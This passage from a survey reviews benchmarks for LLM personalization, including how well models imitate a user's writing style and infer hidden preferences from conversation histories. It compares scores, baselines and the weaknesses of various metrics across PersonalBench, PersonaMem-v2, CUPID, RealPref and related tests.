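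The imitation is weak, but it probably seems worse than a stranger's writing in large part because of how machine text sounds in general. That is still a failure if the text is meant to pass as the user's. The result also isn't unique to LUAR. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested GPT-4o's imitations with six verification methods. Some rejected the imitations more accurately than they rejected real texts by other people, partly because the generated texts had a more varied vocabulary.

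### Newer models and other kinds of writing

PersonalBench comes from one independent researcher, and the April and August papers share their data, so neither independently confirms the other. The April paper describes the five-example method as having no explicit instruction to copy the style, but the August paper prints such an instruction and reports identical scores. The discrepancy matters because Sawant uses those scores to argue that stronger instructions wouldn't help.

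Both generators were compressed 32-billion-parameter models. GLM-4, which Sawant tried on ten bloggers, scored between 0.417 and 0.576, again below the stranger's level. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six larger commercial models on 100 Amazon reviewers, with three reviews as examples. It used LUAR distances, so lower is better. Reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.377, and four other models were further away.

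Only Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better, scoring 0.300, and it did so by copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the examples, and still contained 690 when the prompt forbade copying. Two groups of real reviews by the same people had only 58 sentences in common. A model can therefore raise its LUAR score by reusing a person's sentences.

Results are better for short personal texts. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one sample of a person's writing and asked for texts such as apologies and wedding vows. GPT-5.5's drafts had a similarity of 0.649 to a second text by the same person, which the models hadn't seen, and Claude's had 0.643. The person's own two texts had an average similarity of 0.701, and a draft by the older o4-mini without any sample scored 0.498.

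This is good evidence against a fixed gap between human and machine writing, but weaker evidence that the models imitate individual users. Maier and colleagues report neither the newer models' scores without the sample nor a stranger's score, so they can't rule out that these models just write more like people in general.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) did include a no-history baseline. They tested six models on the writing of 400 everyday authors, generating more than 40,000 texts per model. Each model received a summary of a real text and, in the main condition, five other texts by the same author. They also trained models to verify authorship, and the table shows how often these judged the generated text and the real one to be by the same person.

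| Kind of writing | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The match rate of 95% or more for news is weak evidence of imitation, because models with no examples did nearly as well. The summary determines the subject, and that was probably enough for most of the matches. On email, the examples added about 11 percentage points. Blogs were by far the hardest, and PersonalBench draws on the same blog collection, so its results may be too pessimistic about other kinds of writing.

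Raising the number of examples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing examples on the same subject as the new text made the imitation worse. On email, an attribution model's top five guesses included the right author for only 36% of texts, down from 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of examples shows less of the author's range. In LaMP, by contrast, matching examples by topic produced much of the gain.

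### Which measures of style work

Results for blogs depend heavily on the measure. In a follow-up on a subset of the data, generated blog posts passed verification only 19% of the time. But when Wang and colleagues compared countable features of vocabulary and syntax, 83% of the posts were closer to the target author than to other authors, about the same as for real posts. PersonalBench's function-word measure is similarly lenient, with posts generated without any history scoring 0.741 and the blogger's own posts 0.742.

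*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures themselves on eight kinds of writing. Given a reference text and two candidates, a measure had to pick the candidate closer in style, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the easiest setting, the wrong candidate was a different kind of writing. In the next, it was the same kind of writing by a different author. In the hardest, a language model wrote both candidates, one with a sample of the author's style and one without.

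| Measure | Different kind of writing | Different author | Generated with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| StyleDistance (style vectors) | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| gpt-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| Best combination | 0.967 | 0.802 | 0.693 |

In the last column, the one that matters for personalization, no single measure got much more than two-thirds right. This may be partly because of the test itself, which assumes that a text written with a sample is closer to the author's style. PersonalBench suggests that the difference can be very small.

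Jangra and colleagues favour combining measures because different kinds make different mistakes. ROUGE-1 and StyleDistance had the same average accuracy, 0.722, but their results differed on 35% of the items in the different-author setting. Four inexpensive measures averaged 0.780 together, compared with 0.733 for the best of them alone. Combining measures adds little when a strong judge is available. The best combination averaged 0.821 and gpt-4.1 alone 0.815, a difference within the margin of error, and the combination's weights came from the test data. They didn't test LUAR.

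Combining measures also can't correct a systematic bias in one of them. Adding the trait score to LUAR in PersonalBench would just move the style profile to the top. In the April paper, Sawant prefers to treat disagreement between measures as a warning that one of them is faulty. This is compatible with combining measures if researchers first check that each one can recognise real authors. LUAR passes that test on the blogs, but the trait score barely does, with 0.427 for the right blogger and 0.390 for a different one.

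In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit a language model's drafts until they sounded like their own writing, and also to write texts unaided. Participants' ratings of how much a text sounded like them correlated only weakly with LUAR similarity (r = 0.244). They judged the edited drafts to be just as representative of their style as their unaided writing, but by LUAR similarity those drafts were still closer to the model's style than to their own.

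## PersonaMem-v2: invented users whose preferences are hidden in everyday requests

In PersonaMem-v2, the model responds to a user's requests, such as one for dinner ideas. Copying the user's style helps little here, unlike in PersonalBench and LaMP's writing tasks, where the model writes as the user and can do well by imitating them. Jiang and colleagues invent the users so that they know in advance which responses each one would like. They give each persona a set of preferences and generate conversations that hint at them.

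This kind of ground truth lets designers control things they can't control in real people, such as whether a preference fits a stereotype or belongs to the user's sister. The drawback is that one family of language models decides what the persona likes, how strongly the conversations hint at it and which reply would suit. A model might therefore score well because it has learned how GPT-5 writes about people. (Whether such conversations resemble real ones is a separate problem, which benchmarks built on real chats address.)

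### From a persona to a question

Each of the 1,000 personas starts as a random description from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas. GPT-5 expands it with details such as education, relationships, values and health. Suppose the result is a retired dairy farmer in Wisconsin.

GPT-5 then writes each persona's preferences, more than 20,000 in total. Some fit a stereotype of the persona, some go against it and some are neutral, while others concern health or therapy. The farmer might like country music (stereotypical), prefer window seats on trains (neutral) and avoid dairy (anti-stereotypical). The pipeline checks the stereotype labels against GPT-5's own stereotypes, by showing it only the preference and having it describe the sort of person most likely to hold it. If GPT-5 describes a young city-dweller, avoiding dairy counts as anti-stereotypical for the farmer.

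PersonaMem-v2 hides each preference in a conversation of two to six turns about something else. The farmer, for example, asks a chatbot to translate a note for a German exchange student. The note says there is porridge for breakfast and the carton in the fridge is oat milk, because the farmer stopped drinking cow's milk when the herd went. The chatbot translates the note, and neither side discusses what the farmer likes to eat.

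Some conversations are designed to be difficult. The user may change their mind, ask the chatbot to forget something, paste in a message someone else wrote, or reveal a phone number that a responsible assistant should not use.

The pipeline joins a persona's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens and keeps them in order where order matters, so a changed preference always comes after the original. A longer version extends the history to 128,000 tokens by adding conversations unrelated to the persona's preferences, about debugging code and solving maths problems.

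The new request comes at the end. The farmer might ask what to cook for friends, and the model would choose among replies suggesting a cheese fondue, a carbonara, a buttery beef stew and a coconut curry. All four are sensible, but only the curry fits the farmer's preference. In a second format, the model writes its own reply, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether it reflects the recorded preference.

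The dataset has 5,000 questions for testing, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. The test questions come from 200 personas (25 per persona), according to *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026).

### What the filters remove

A question has to pass four checks, each decided by several GPT-5 votes:

- GPT-5 can't answer it correctly without the conversation history.
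- The right reply reflects the user's true preference.
- None of the wrong replies does.
- The text is clean, with no leftovers such as "Sure, here is the answer."

Only about 30% of the generated questions pass the checks. The farmer's question might well fail the first one, because GPT-5 could pick out the curry as the only dish without dairy. But this check removes only questions with giveaways that GPT-5 can exploit. Another model might exploit different giveaways, or happen to choose the kind of reply that tends to be right.

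### Scores with and without the history

Guessing gives 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, list the original scores for individual models:

| Model | 32,000-token history | 128,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 41.4% |
| o4-mini | – | 38.9% |
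| GPT-4.1 | – | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 37.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 33.9% |

The summary figures in the original paper are slightly inconsistent. Its abstract gives 37% to 48% for frontier models, while the main text gives 40% to 55% for versions of GPT-5. *RealCompanion* (2026) quotes 37% to 55%, which combines the bottom of the first range with the top of the second. The two ranges in the original paper may cover different mixtures of question format and history length, but GPT-5-nano's 33.9% is below both.

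Jiang and colleagues report no significant gain from shortening the history to 32,000 tokens, even though this removes only irrelevant conversations. They conclude that models struggle to interpret the hints rather than to find them in a long text. Yet the two models with scores at both lengths gained more than four points from the shorter history. If both runs used all 5,000 questions, the standard error of each score is only about 0.7 points, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Irrelevant material probably does some harm, but it can't be the main problem, because both models still got more than half the questions wrong without it.

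Jiang and colleagues also say that models with strong reasoning do best, naming GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. The multiple-choice scores only partly support this, because o4-mini scored below GPT-5-Chat on the long histories.

More seriously, the original results lack a no-history baseline for the finished test. Two later papers supply one. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two models below as part of work on a commercial memory system, and *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the other two.

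| Model | No history | Full history | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.6% | 44.6% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.0% | 49.3% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.6% | 56.9% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.6% | 52.7% | 26.1 |

Qwen3.5-397B scored almost as well with no information about the user as GPT-5-Chat did with the user's history in 2025. With the full history, Qwen scored four points higher than DeepSeek's model, but the history raised Qwen's score less than half as much as it raised DeepSeek's. Ranking these two models by raw accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order as a measure of what they learn about the user.

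Part of the explanation is probably that some questions reward a generic reply. Yang and colleagues point out that when the user has asked the chatbot to forget something, the right option is the one that doesn't use it. A model that knows nothing about the user and prefers bland replies gets those questions right. Seeing the user's history can even lower a model's score. On requests for general knowledge, Qwen3.5-397B scored 64.4% without the history and 51.9% with it.

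Multiple choice may also make the task easier by hinting at what to look for. A model that sees "coconut curry" among the replies can search its memory for anything about dairy, whereas a real assistant has to think of dairy unprompted. Lu and colleagues found that providing the full history raised multiple-choice accuracy for both their models but barely changed their scores for free answers, which went from 0.256 to 0.227 for Qwen and from 0.291 to 0.302 for DeepSeek. In the original tests, however, GPT-5-Chat did about equally well in both formats (45.6% and 46.2%). It is hard to say which result is more accurate because the judges differed. Lu and colleagues used a single model with 9 billion parameters.

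### What the stereotype split shows

Averaged over all the models and both history lengths, the original scores depend heavily on the kind of preference:

| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9% ± 5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6% ± 3.3 |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0% ± 5.0 |
| Unchanged over time | 40.1% ± 2.7 |
| Changed over time | 35.4% ± 10.5 |
| The user's own | 42.1% ± 4.9 |
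| Someone else's | 17.5% ± 11.7 |

The fall of nearly 16 points from stereotypical to anti-stereotypical preferences suggests that models lean on population priors. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model works out the preference from the history in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest. On neutral preferences, where a stereotype is no help, the guesses succeed a quarter of the time:

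k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.416, so k = 0.22

If the hints are equally clear in all three groups, k is the same for each. The guesses must then succeed 34% of the time on stereotypical preferences and only 14% of the time on anti-stereotypical ones. So the scores are consistent with models that infer about a fifth of the preferences in every group and let a stereotype steer their guesses about the rest. (The no-history scores of newer models suggest that guesses can succeed more often than 25%, in which case k would be smaller.)

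The 33.0% is more informative than the higher figures because stereotypes don't help with these questions and may lead to a wrong reply. A model that does well on them has probably used what the person said. The average is only slightly above chance.

However, this comparison is imperfect because the three groups contain different preferences in different conversations, and GPT-5 may write clearer hints for a preference that fits the persona. A matched test would avoid this by giving the same oat-milk note to both the farmer and, say, a yoga teacher in Berlin. Since the evidence would be identical, any difference in accuracy would come from the preferences the model associates with farmers and yoga teachers. APM and VIBE-Bench use another solution, which is to assign preferences by a random rule so that no stereotype can predict them.

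The released histories include system messages that describe the persona, so a model can learn that the user is a farmer and apply a stereotype without reading any of the conversations. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) removes these messages before testing. The filter for questions answerable without the history doesn't exclude questions that can be answered from the description, because it withholds the description too. A baseline with the description but no conversations would show how much of the 48.9% comes from stereotypes alone.

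### Whose preference is it?

People often ask chatbots for help with things that concern somebody else. If a user wants to polish a birthday message to a sister who loves carbonara, the conversation reveals the sister's food preference but not the user's. A model that attributes every preference to the user will later recommend carbonara to them.

The models averaged 17.5% on such questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that missed the evidence should score about 25%, so a lower score suggests that it noticed the preference but attributed it to the wrong person. This may not be true of every model, since the scores had a spread of 11.7 points. The problem persists in 2026. Yang and colleagues tested four memory systems on the 522 test questions of this kind, and three scored 20.5% or less. They trace the difficulty to when a system saves a fact. If it stores a sister's taste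 as the user's, every later step relies on that mistake.

Their own system, Reglos, scored 35.4%, up from 21.3% before they added a trained search component and three rules. One rule withholds the user's record if the best-matching conversation is only about another person's life. These changes also raised accuracy on requests to forget from 64.4% to 78.1%, but accuracy on the user's own preferences hardly changed (65.6% and 66.1%).

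Reglos achieved the best overall score, 67.7% with Qwen3.8-27B. That is 18 points more than the same model with the full history and about 14 more than the best rival memory system. But most of its lead over its rivals came from questions that reward not using personal facts, which is a valuable skill in an assistant but a different one from working out what someone wants. On sensitive information it scored 88.1%, against 42.9% to 47.6% for the others. Among the five ordinary kinds of preference, it led by 8.4 points on therapy background and by at most 3.5 points on three others, and was slightly behind on health conditions.

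Reglos also benefits from the multiple-choice format. It searches the history separately for each of the four possible replies, and compares each reply with what the user has asked to have forgotten and with facts about other people. Without that comparison, accuracy on the validation questions fell from 69.6% to 63.4%. A real assistant isn't given a list of replies, although it could check its own drafts the same way.

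### Can the history support the answer?

Inventing the user guarantees that a right answer exists, but a reader may be unable to infer it from the conversation, because GPT-5 may give the persona a preference and then hint at it too faintly or not at all.

Yang and colleagues traced the causes of 159 wrong answers that their system gave during development. GPT-5.5 checked whether the necessary fact appeared in the conversation, in the stored memory and in the text shown to the answering model, and the researchers verified its labels by hand. In 31% of cases, the text shown to the answering model included the fact, but the model still chose the wrong answer. In 16%, the system had failed to save a stated fact, and in 4% it had saved the fact but not retrieved it. In the other 48%, the conversation never stated the fact.

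Because the benchmark is about unstated preferences, some questions in that last group may call for inference, while others may be impossible to answer. The system got between 54% and 61% of the validation questions right while its harness (the code that decides what the model sees) was under development. If the traced errors are typical, that means roughly a fifth of all questions depend on a fact that the conversation doesn't state. People would need to read the histories to find out how many of those a careful reader could answer, and that number would set a realistic ceiling for the benchmark.

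### Does training improve inference?

Jiang and colleagues also used the data to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 questions about personas that don't appear in the test. They first fine-tuned it on sample answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight attempts at each question and the training made the better ones more likely. Four in five questions were multiple choice, and the model was rewarded for choosing the right reply. The others were open-ended, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat set the reward.

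| Version of Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 35.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000-token memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The version in the last row never sees the whole history at once. It reads up to 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a memory of at most 2,048 tokens after each part:

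new memory = model(next part of history, old memory)

After eight updates to its memory, the model answers the request from that memory alone. It writes the memory before it receives the request, so it has to predict which details will matter. One memory recorded that the user liked being outdoors in spring but avoided grass and flowers because of a mild pollen allergy.

Both trained versions beat GPT-5-Chat despite having only 4 billion parameters. The model may have learned to infer people's preferences better, or it may have learned patterns specific to GPT-5's writing, since GPT-5 wrote the personas, conversations and replies in both the training and the test data. For example, it could learn that an incidental detail in an email is nearly always there for a reason, which is not true of real emails. It could also learn which kinds of facts GPT-5's questions tend to cover, which would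 help it decide what to put in a memory.

Some of what the model learned was specific to the question format. When Jiang and colleagues trained it only on multiple choice, its score on open questions was 13.1 points lower than with mixed training. Training only on open questions lowered the multiple-choice score by 18.2 points. (Ke and colleagues seem to have confused the versions, since their comparison mistakenly gives the reinforcement-learning model 35.6%, the score of the version trained only on open questions.) The good results on open questions are also inconclusive, because GPT-5-Chat judged both the training and the test.

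A fairer test is whether the benefit carries over to data from elsewhere. Lu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on PersonaMem-v2's training set to write notes about a user for a larger model to act on. On PersonaMem-v2, its notes raised the larger models' accuracy by about 14 points compared with notes from the untrained version, which also saw the request. They also tested it on VitaBench 2.0, where a model orders deliveries and books travel for users with unstated preferences. The trained version's notes raised the average reward from 0.290 to 0.357 when DeepSeek's model acted on them, but lowered it slightly, from 0.341 to 0.329, when Qwen's did. VitaBench also tests tool use, which makes the comparison less direct.

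Reglos shows a similar pattern. Its developers tuned it on PersonaMem-v2's validation questions, and it leads that benchmark by a wide margin. On the 30 preference questions in LongMemEval, a test of chatbots' long-term memory, it got 18 right, while two rival systems got 22 and 23. The sample is small, but if the tuning had made Reglos better at inferring preferences in general, it would probably have done better on these questions.

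Ke and colleagues report 62.9% for another trained version of Qwen3-4B, which compresses the history into numerical vectors instead of text. They compare their model's free-form answers with other models' multiple-choice scores, so its lead over the 55.2% in the table is uncertain. Their own two scores are easier to compare, and accuracy fell from 62.9% to 51.9% with the longer history. This is further evidence that irrelevant conversations lower accuracy.

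### The first PersonaMem and later scores

The original PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), was smaller and relied mostly on preferences that users stated openly. It has 20 personas and more than 180 histories, all created with GPT-4o, and the longest history has about a million tokens. The best of 15 models scored 52%, again with four options per question.

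The models' scores varied widely by type of question. They averaged 72% when they had to recall why a user's preference had changed, and 62% when they had to follow the changes. They averaged 36% on the type of question closest to preference inference, which asks the model to apply the reason behind a preference to a new situation. In one example, a user likes a yoga class because it happens at the same time every week, and later complains of having no time to cook. The right reply suggests a weekly delivery of bento boxes. The models did worst, at 18%, when asked to suggest something the user hadn't already mentioned.

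Three people checked 90 of these questions. They judged the designated reply correct in 97.8% of cases and the best of the four in 90.0%. The check is small, but it tests the ground truth without relying on GPT-5's votes.

Scores on the first version of PersonaMem have since risen. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) reports that its own trained system scored 69.2% overall and 68.4% on applying preferences to new situations, but gives no separate score for suggesting new ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% in 2025 but 40% in this paper, so the test conditions also differ from the original ones.

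On PersonaMem-v2, elaborate memory systems often do no better than a simple search of the history. *Memory Tax* (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B and 40 of the 200 test personas. Two versions of plain search scored 46.8% and 48.7%, and two trained memory systems scored 42.1% and 48.4%. With Qwen3.5-397B, the memory notes from Lu and colleagues' trained model scored 53.7%, higher than their other memory systems but lower than giving the model the full history.

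*PersonaMem-v3* bases its users partly on real people, on the grounds that purely synthetic personas can't reproduce the many small signals people leave online. It starts from more than a million recorded interactions with social media posts. To protect privacy, each of its 200 users combines the records of about ten people with similar interests. In one task, the model ranks 16 posts, and the target is a post the user later engaged with. For most other tasks, GPT-5.5 turns the records into a persona with preferences and a personal history, so the ground truth still depends on a language model's interpretation of those records.

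Claude Opus 4.8 has the best overall score on this version, 53.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 53.4%. These scores can't be compared with those for PersonaMem-v2 because the tasks are different. On ordinary chatbot requests, GPT-5.5 scored 46.6% when given the user's entire history and 57.7% when given only a short written memory.

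## CUPID and RealPref: preferences shown through feedback and hints

In PersonaMem-v2, users mention something about themselves in passing and the chatbot carries on with the task. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models can infer preferences from users' complaints about the answers they get. A simulated user asks for help and keeps objecting to the answers until satisfied. The preference behind the objections holds only in one context, such as work with a certain colleague or tool, so the model also has to work out where it applies.

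RealPref, introduced in *Towards Realistic Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), varies how directly the user reveals a preference. It expresses the same preference in four ways, from a plain statement to remarks scattered over several conversations.

### One request and eight earlier conversations

One of CUPID's 252 personas is Marcus Chen, a high school chemistry teacher. For the regular class, Chen wants slides built around visual demonstrations and animations, with the detailed text hidden in notes. For the more demanding Advanced Placement (AP) class, Chen wants full written explanations, with visuals reduced to small diagrams in the corners.

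Those preferences come from the dataset, but the conversations here are invented to show how a test item works. Chen asks for an outline of AP slides on chemical equilibrium. The history holds eight earlier conversations. Two are about AP slides, two about slides for the regular class, and four about other things, such as labelling the storeroom. In one AP conversation, the assistant proposes an animation of a reversible reaction, and Chen replies that nobody can revise from a moving picture. The assistant then adds two lines of text, and Chen says that a student who got lost in class would still be lost.

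Only the two AP conversations are relevant to the new request. They suggest that the outline should explain everything in writing and keep the pictures small. A model that relies on the conversations about the regular class will do the opposite.

GPT-4o plays the user. It checks each answer against a list of the preference's parts, scores it from 1 to 10 and hints at something still missing. The conversation ends only when the score reaches 10. The assistant is a small Llama model, which Kim and colleagues chose because a weak assistant needs more correcting. The histories therefore probably contain more evidence of the preference than real ones would, since many people would give up after the second attempt and fix the answer themselves.

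### Scoring the inferred preference and the response

CUPID has two tasks. In one, the model states the preference it thinks the user has, and GPT-4o splits both this and the true preference into separate items. An item earns 1 if the other preference fully covers it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 otherwise. Then

precision = average mark of the items the model inferred

recall = average mark of the items in the true preference

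F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model infers that Chen wants full written explanations, small diagrams, formal language and a practice question at the end. Two of these four items are right, so precision is 0.5. The true preference has three parts (text comes first, visuals are small, visuals sit in the corners) and the model found two of them, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Listing everything a teacher might want would raise recall but lower precision.

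In the other task, the model writes the outline, and GPT-4o scores it from 1 to 10 on how well it satisfies the true preference. Kim and colleagues also ran both tasks with only the relevant conversations in the history, and ran the writing task with the true preference in the prompt.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, relevant conversations only | Response score | Response score, preference given |
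|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.16 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.68 | 9.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 71.4 | 6.47 | 9.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.9 | 56.9 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 5.78 | 9.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.8 | 53.7 | 44.4 | 66.8 | 6.54 | 9.43 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.46 | 9.20 |
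| o3-mini | 33.6 | 47.9 | 39.5 | 57.1 | 6.76 | 9.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.8 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 67.7 | 6.14 | 8.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2 | 45.1 | 36.2 | 66.5 | 4.93 | 8.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 30.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 4.76 | 7.36 |

These models are now old, but the pattern across the columns is still informative. Removing the irrelevant conversations raised F1 by 18 to 30 points, even though the whole history averages only about 8,000 tokens, well within the models' context limits. Much of the difficulty is therefore in deciding which conversations matter. Even with only the relevant conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's precision was 69.6%, so about 30% of what it inferred was wrong or irrelevant.

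Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 took the user's preference from the wrong context in 86% of its answers. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40%, and in another 50% it relied on the request itself or on common sense instead of the history.

Replacing each conversation with a summary written by the same model helped Mistral 7B, the weakest model, the most, raising its F1 from 28.6 to 41.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 fell slightly, to 53.3. The gains were mostly in recall, so the summaries seem to have helped models extract preferences but not choose among contexts.

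### What the context condition adds

Each persona has three test items, for a total of 756. "Consistent" items have no directly conflicting preference in the history. "Contrastive" items add a similar context where the user has the opposite preference, like Chen's regular class. In "changing" items, the user used to have the opposite preference in the same context, for example if Chen had asked for AP slides full of pictures last year.

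Some simple rules don't work on contrastive items. A model that always applies the latest preference will fail whenever a conversation about the regular class, or the storeroom, comes last. Applying the most frequent preference doesn't work either, because each of the two opposing preferences appears in two conversations.

Average F1 across the ten models was 42.1 on consistent items, 39.9 on contrastive items and 47.4 on changing items. The opposing preference in contrastive items lowered F1 by only 2.2 points relative to consistent items, presumably because the consistent items already contain six conversations from other contexts that can mislead a model.

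The high score on changing items is more surprising. Kim and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards recent conversations. Their histories favour models with that bias because the relevant conversations come later in changing items, around sixth out of eight on average, compared with around third in the other two types. A model can therefore do better on changing items without detecting any change. But the two models with the highest F1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did best on consistent items.

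There are other ways to score well without inferring much. Some preferences are easy to guess; many people would expect AP slides to have more text than slides for a regular class. Human annotators checked that the new request didn't reveal the preference, but the experiments don't test models without the history. On the writing task, a model could also copy the format of the last answer in the matching conversation, which the simulated user had just given full marks.

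Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have done well because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the data. To test this, Kim and colleagues generated small new datasets with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still ranked first at inferring preferences.

### A known preference in the wrong situation

Seven of the ten models scored above 9 when given the true preference, so most of them could follow it. But in CUPID, a preference given to the model always applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests models on cases where it may not apply. It gives them a stored preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which calls for using the preference.

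In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only single-origin, hand-poured coffee is at a market and asks which drink to buy. In the first, the user's wristband has enough credit for a pour-over, and in the second it has only enough for the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four replies, it picked a suitable one each time. When it wrote its own answer to the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

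| Model | Right choice in both situations | Own answer suitable in both | Own answers use the preference in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The other four models fell between these extremes. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two kinds of score follow different rules. Still, all eight models used the preference in both situations in at least 71% of the scored pairs. A prompt explaining that a preference can be true but not apply raised GPT-6 Astra's share of suitable pairs from 17.9% to 26.8%.

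The coffee example also shows that the ground truth can be debatable, since someone who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice to wait.

Finding the right conversation may not be enough either. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) examined preferences about how an assistant should interact with its user. Retrieval returned which tasks the user had done, with whom and when, but rarely the interaction preferences stated in those conversations. With every memory system tested, the assistant also mistakenly applied preferences from one context to another.

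### PrefEval: an earlier comparison of stated and implicit preferences

The New Orleans example comes from PrefEval, in which Zhao and colleagues compared stated and implicit preferences in 2025. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a request, and presents each preference in three forms:

- In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence.
- In the choice-based form, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them.
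- In the persona-driven form, the user reveals the preference in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else.

Up to 100,000 tokens of other people's real chatbot conversations then separate the preference from the request.

Neither implicit form requires much inference. In the examples Guo and colleagues point to, a choice-based user says that documentaries don't really interest them, and a persona-driven user mentions a severe gluten intolerance. Both are plain statements in inconspicuous places. The implicit forms were still harder for models. Claude and Llama models struggled more with the persona-driven form, and Mistral models with the choice-based one.

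The results for explicit preferences help explain why. Zhao and colleagues tried adding a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences. These are the shares of restaurant requests on which three models followed a stated preference:

| Model | 3,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens, reminder | 103,000 tokens | 103,000 tokens, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
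| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

With the short history, Gemini could evidently find and follow the preference, but it rarely did so without a reminder. With the long history, the reminder no longer helped, which suggests that Gemini couldn't find the preference. Neither failure involved inferring a preference, because the user had stated it outright.

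### Four ways to say the same thing

RealPref has 100 user profiles with 13 preferences each. Ten of the 13 appear in the user's conversations, and GPT-4.1 wrote each of them in four forms. One user finds gym routines dull and would rather dance at community events:

| Form | What the user says |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | Asks for fitness ideas, and says that gym routines are monotonous and dancing is better |
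| Contextualized mention | Asks for cheap weekend activities, and a little later mentions never having been into gym workouts |
| Stylistic expression | Asks how to unwind after work, and jokes that the mere thought of a treadmill brings on sleep |
| Experience feedback | Asks for gym tips in one conversation, and in a later one reports that a flash mob was more fun than any gym session |

The test request is for ways to stay active, and a generic answer would probably include the gym. Claude Sonnet 4 rates each open-ended answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality.

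With a history of 37,000 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best after a direct statement of the preference, worse after a contextualized mention and worst after either kind of hint. The two kinds of hint didn't differ reliably. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the advantage of the direct statement was statistically significant on all three ratings. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent differences, perhaps because they seldom used the preference, no matter how the user expressed it.

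Longer histories also lowered scores. In tests with experience feedback, Guo and colleagues lengthened the history from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000, and both GPT-5 models did significantly worse at each step. They also did worse when the history stayed at 142,000 tokens but more of the irrelevant material came after the preference, so the distance between the preference and the request matters as well as the total length.

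### What the gap between statements and hints measures

Like *HorizonBench*, RealPref lets researchers compare a model's scores on stated and hinted versions of the same preference. If a hint makes the preference harder to work out but no harder to find or act on, the gap between the scores shows how much worse the model does because it has to infer the preference. A model that forgets old conversations would score badly on both versions, so the gap would be small.

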